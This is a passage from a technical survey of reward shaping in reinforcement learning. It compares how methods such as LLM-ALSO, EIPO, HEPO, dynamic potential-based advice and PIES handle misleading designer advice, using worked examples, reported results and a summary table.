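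On the hardest map, with three agents and four pieces of food, LLM-ALSO reached a best true return of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for fixed shaping and 0.75 for training on the true reward alone. On a smaller map with a different learning algorithm, fixed shaping did worse than no shaping (0.76 against 0.85), while LLM-ALSO reached 0.95. The second result is some evidence that LLM-ALSO can avoid shaping that slows learning, though the advice was not deliberately bad.

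For the hardest map, the diagnostic run, the initial search and the trial copies take about 22 million environment steps in total, compared with 10 million for the final run. The final run reuses some of this work, but training on the true reward alone had only 10 million steps in total. The reported results also follow the winning copies from one stage to the next, so part of the advantage may come from picking lucky runs.

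Two recent methods for language models adapt their weights by a different rule. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to compare two answers by writing out a panel discussion. Four rewards score the verdict and the discussion's quality, efficiency and format, and each has a target score. The algorithm raises a reward's weight when its average score is below the target and lowers the weight, more slowly and within fixed limits, when the average is above it.

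Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, train models to choose chess moves and reward individual claims in their reasoning that a program can check. If μₖ is the running average score on claims of type k, between 0 and 1, the weight of that type is proportional to

e^((1−μₖ)/T)

with a minimum so that no type disappears. The temperature T controls how much the weights differ. With two types of claim, scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and T = 0.2, the weights would be about 5 and 95 percent before the minimum applies.

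Neither method is bilevel or learns weights per state. The weights depend on how well the model scores on each term, not on whether the term improves the final answers. If a term is misleading, a model that has correctly learned to ignore it will score poorly on it, and the rule will then tend to raise the term's weight instead of lowering it. The minimum weights also prevent either method from switching a term off.

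Kim and colleagues want sound reasoning for its own sake, so this isn't a flaw in the setting for which they designed their rule. When they trained Qwen3-8B, the average error in its estimated winning chances was 0.452 without rewards for its claims and 0.218 with them, while move accuracy barely changed (0.534 and 0.536). An outer loop based only on move accuracy would therefore have had little signal to keep the rewards for sound reasoning. Both papers report that adaptive weights beat fixed ones, but neither includes a test with misleading terms.

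### Holding the policy to a reference

With a constraint, a method can use the advice freely as long as the resulting policy does well enough on the true reward. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) presents EIPO, which does this for novelty bonuses. EIPO maximises the sum of the true reward and the bonus, while requiring the policy to earn as much true reward as the best policy for the true reward alone. Nobody knows in advance how much that best policy would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy on the true reward and uses it as the reference.

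A multiplier α, which can't be negative, enforces the condition. The shaped policy trains on

r̃ = (1 + α) · r + f

and the algorithm updates the multiplier by

α ← α − η · (J(π) − J(π_ref))

where J is the expected true return, π_ref is the reference policy and η is a step size. If the shaped policy falls behind, α grows and the true reward counts for more. Dividing r̃ by 1 + α shows that this amounts to a single shaping weight of 1/(1+α), the same in every state. It can shrink toward zero but never become negative, so EIPO can't invert the advice.

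In the two-action task, where A earns a true reward of 1 and B a misleading bonus of 2, the shaped policy prefers B until α exceeds 1. Suppose it already picks B more than 99 percent of the time, while the reference has learned to pick A. The gap in true return is then about −0.99, and with η = 0.01, α passes 1 after about 100 updates. The one-step gradient of BiPaRS is nearly zero at such a policy, but the performance gap is still large, so a constraint seems better suited to correcting a policy that already follows bad advice.

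In practice, EIPO might not measure the gap this well. It estimates the gap from the reference policy's runs, using importance sampling and assuming that the two policies are similar, but here they are almost opposites. The reference seldom picks B, so most batches would contain no B and show almost no gap. Measuring each policy on its own runs would avoid this problem.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with the RND novelty bonus. Adding the bonus with a fixed weight had a 49 percent chance of beating training on the true reward alone, and EIPO had a 65 percent chance. In a small navigation task, the agent earned novelty bonuses from objects that kept changing position in a corridor, which distracted it from the goal. The agent with the plain bonus did worse than one trained on the true reward alone, and the EIPO agent did better than both.

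The navigation task is a real case of misleading shaping, but the evidence doesn't cover mistakes made by a human designer. Chen and colleagues suggest that EIPO might also work for reward shaping in general. EIPO's gains were less consistent in preliminary tests with another novelty bonus.

The protection also depends on how well the reference performs. If the true reward is so rare that the reference earns none, a policy that earns none also satisfies the condition. Nothing then increases the multiplier, and if it starts at zero, EIPO amounts to naive addition.

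Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) respond to this weakness in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* by changing the reference policy. Their method, HEPO, uses the same formula for r̃ but trains the reference policy on the designer's reward alone. The shaped policy must therefore obtain at least as much true reward as a policy that only follows the advice.

On 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered rewards, HEPO had a 62 percent chance of beating a policy trained on the engineered reward alone. EIPO and a sum of the two rewards did not beat that policy overall. In a smaller comparison on standard robot tasks, HEPO did notably worse when its reference policy trained on the true reward instead of the engineered one, and it sometimes fell below the policy trained on the engineered reward alone. HEPO's change of reference is therefore an improvement when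 the engineered reward is good.

HEPO's constraint can be useless when the advice is bad. In the two-action task, the policy that follows the advice picks B and earns no true reward, so every policy meets the constraint. The multiplier starts at zero and stays there, so HEPO trains on the plain sum of the rewards and also picks B.

The experiments are more encouraging than this example. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. This test is closer to real design mistakes than those of BiPaRS and BARFI. The researchers trained policies on each reward and scaled the scores so that the original engineered reward gives 1. HEPO averaged 0.94 over the middle half of the runs, compared with 0.44 for training on the students' rewards alone. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards.

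Some students had scaled the terms badly. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. The averages pool all twelve rewards, so they don't show how well HEPO performs when a sign is wrong. The comparison policy never received the true reward, and the results for the students' rewards don't include naive addition, so part of HEPO's gain may come simply from adding the true reward.

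Across the twelve rewards, HEPO's score correlated at 0.9 with the score from following the advice alone. This fits the two-action calculation, because how well HEPO does depends heavily on how good its reference is.

Potential-based shaping scored 0.00 in the same study, but that baseline used the designer's reward as the potential. The same construction caused problems in Gupta and colleagues' cart-pole experiment when the advice depended on actions. A low score after limited training doesn't show that the optimal policy has changed, so Lee and colleagues' benchmark results don't establish their conclusion that policy invariance rarely holds in practice.

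Both constraint methods train two policies. HEPO collects half of each batch with each policy and trains both on the whole batch, so it needs no more environment steps than ordinary training. But it needs more memory and computation, which Lee and colleagues see as an obstacle for large language models. They also have no proof that HEPO converges to an optimal policy.

A designer could require the shaped policy to match both references, although this would require a third policy. The requirement would protect the shaped policy when rewards are sparse and the advice is good, or when rewards are learnable and the advice is bad, but not if neither reference earned any true reward.

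### The flaw in dynamic potential-based advice

Dynamic potential-based advice, the baseline in the BiPaRS experiments, was an attempt to get policy invariance for any advice whatsoever. It learns a potential Φ(s,a), which starts at zero and moves toward

−f(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′)

The agent receives γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) as its shaping reward. Once Φ has converged, this difference equals f on average, so the agent gets the designer's advice in a form that looks potential-based. The original argument for invariance was that shaping shifts the value of each action only by its initial potential, which is zero.

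Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. Let Φₜ be the potential at time t, and abbreviate Φₜ(sₜ,aₜ) as Φₜ. From time t onward, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) + γ(γΦₜ₊₂ − Φₜ₊₁) + γ²(γΦₜ₊₃ − Φₜ₊₂) + …

The intermediate terms cancel and leave −Φₜ(sₜ,aₜ), which uses the potential when the agent acts, not at the start of training. By then Φ has been trained on the advice and differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

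The bias can be as large as the one from naive addition. Once Φ has settled, −Φ(s,a) is the discounted total of advice the agent expects after taking action a, which is exactly what naive addition would have added to the action's value. In the two-action task, Φ for action B settles at −2, and B's shaping reward is 2. This bias probably explains why the method did so badly in Hu and colleagues' cart-pole tests with misleading shaping rewards.

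Behboudian and colleagues note that the method's developers missed the failure because they hadn't tested whether advice could lead to a suboptimal policy. The algebra also suggests adding Φₜ(s,a) back whenever the agent compares actions. This correction restores invariance but also removes the advice from the comparison, which may be why the corrected version no longer sped up learning when the advice was good.

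### Advice that fades

Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the true reward and a separate value function Φ from the advice, this time without the minus sign. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for choosing an action as

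a = the action that maximises Q(s,a) + ξΦ(s,a)

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agent begins by following both sources and ends by following Q alone.

In the two-action task, the agent prefers B until ξ falls below 0.5 if the misleading bonus is 2, or below 0.1 if it is 10. By then, random exploration has given Q an estimate of A's true reward, so the agent can switch to A immediately. A policy trained on the shaped reward would first have to unlearn its preference for B.

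When ξ reaches zero, PIES becomes an ordinary learner on the true reward, so it finds the optimal policy whenever that learner would. This is an advantage over BiPaRS, but the guarantee holds only in the limit and doesn't bound the time lost to bad advice. Behboudian and colleagues report that PIES reached the optimal policy with misleading advice and learned faster with useful advice.

PIES needs no extra runs, but the designer has to choose a schedule for fading the bias. The bias should fade slowly if the advice is good and quickly if it is bad, and the designer doesn't know in advance which it is. Satsangi and Behboudian therefore replace the schedule with a test. In their simplest version, Lazy PIES, the agent follows either Q or Φ for a whole episode, with equal probability. Once the average true return from following Φ falls below the average from following Q, the agent drops Φ permanently.

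The equal split matters because Q starts untrained. Suppose the advice always earns 0.5, while Q's return rises evenly from 0 to 1 over its first 100 episodes. Q overtakes the advice after about 50 of its episodes, but its average return doesn't reach 0.5 until about its 100th. An algorithm that mostly picked the better average would keep following the advice and give Q few chances to improve.

Lazy PIES can also drop good advice by accident. With sparse rewards, both averages may be zero for a long time, and one lucky success while following Q is then enough to eliminate Φ. A more elaborate version, Racing PIES, predicts future returns and waits until its confidence intervals separate. It computes these intervals as if successive predictions were independent, but each prediction uses most of the same data as the last, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

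Fading can also apply to the reward itself. In their Atari experiments, Chen and colleagues also tested a novelty bonus that gradually shrank. This fading bonus beat the constant one, but EIPO had a 59 percent chance of beating the fading bonus. EIPO reduced the bonus's influence over time in most games but increased it in some, which a fixed fading schedule can't do.

### What weights per state add

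All of these alternatives apply the same factor to a piece of advice in every state at a given time, so unlike weights per state, they can't keep its good parts while dropping or inverting its bad ones. ROSA also sets shaping rewards state by state, but without human advice.

The half-wrong cart-pole test supports this advantage over a single learned weight. It didn't include a constraint or fading advice, and the tests of those methods didn't include BiPaRS or BARFI. Lee and colleagues note that HEPO can work with learned shaping rewards, so a designer could use weights per state to separate good advice from bad and a constraint to check the resulting policy, ideally against a reference policy trained on the true reward. Comparing the two policies would provide evidence of harm even after the weight gradient had nearly vanished.

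| Method | How finely it adjusts the advice | Guarantee | Extra environment steps | Behaviour under bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPaRS | By state or state-action pair | None for the complete algorithm | A second run in each round | Can invert or drop it only where it is wrong, if the outer gradient is informative |
| BiPaRS with a single weight | Whole task | None for the complete algorithm | A second run in each round | Can invert it if it is wrong everywhere, but can't separate good states from bad |
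| LLM-ALSO | By potential | None, but each change must beat a no-change control | About 22 million for a final run of 10 million on the hardest map | Can drop a potential but not invert it |
| Adaptive term weights in language models | By reward term | None | None for the weights | May raise the weight of a bad term |
| EIPO | Whole task, changing over time | As good as the true-reward reference, if the condition holds | None, because the two policies share data | Weakens it if the reference earns true reward |
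| HEPO | Whole task, changing over time | As good as following the advice alone, if the condition holds | None, because the two policies share data | Can reduce to naive addition |
| PIES | Whole task, on a fixed schedule | Optimal in the limit if the underlying learner is | None, but bad advice wastes early training | Follows it at first, then drops it |
| Lazy PIES | Whole episodes | Never drops the true-reward learner | None, but half the episodes follow the advice until it is dropped | Drops it once its average true return falls behind |
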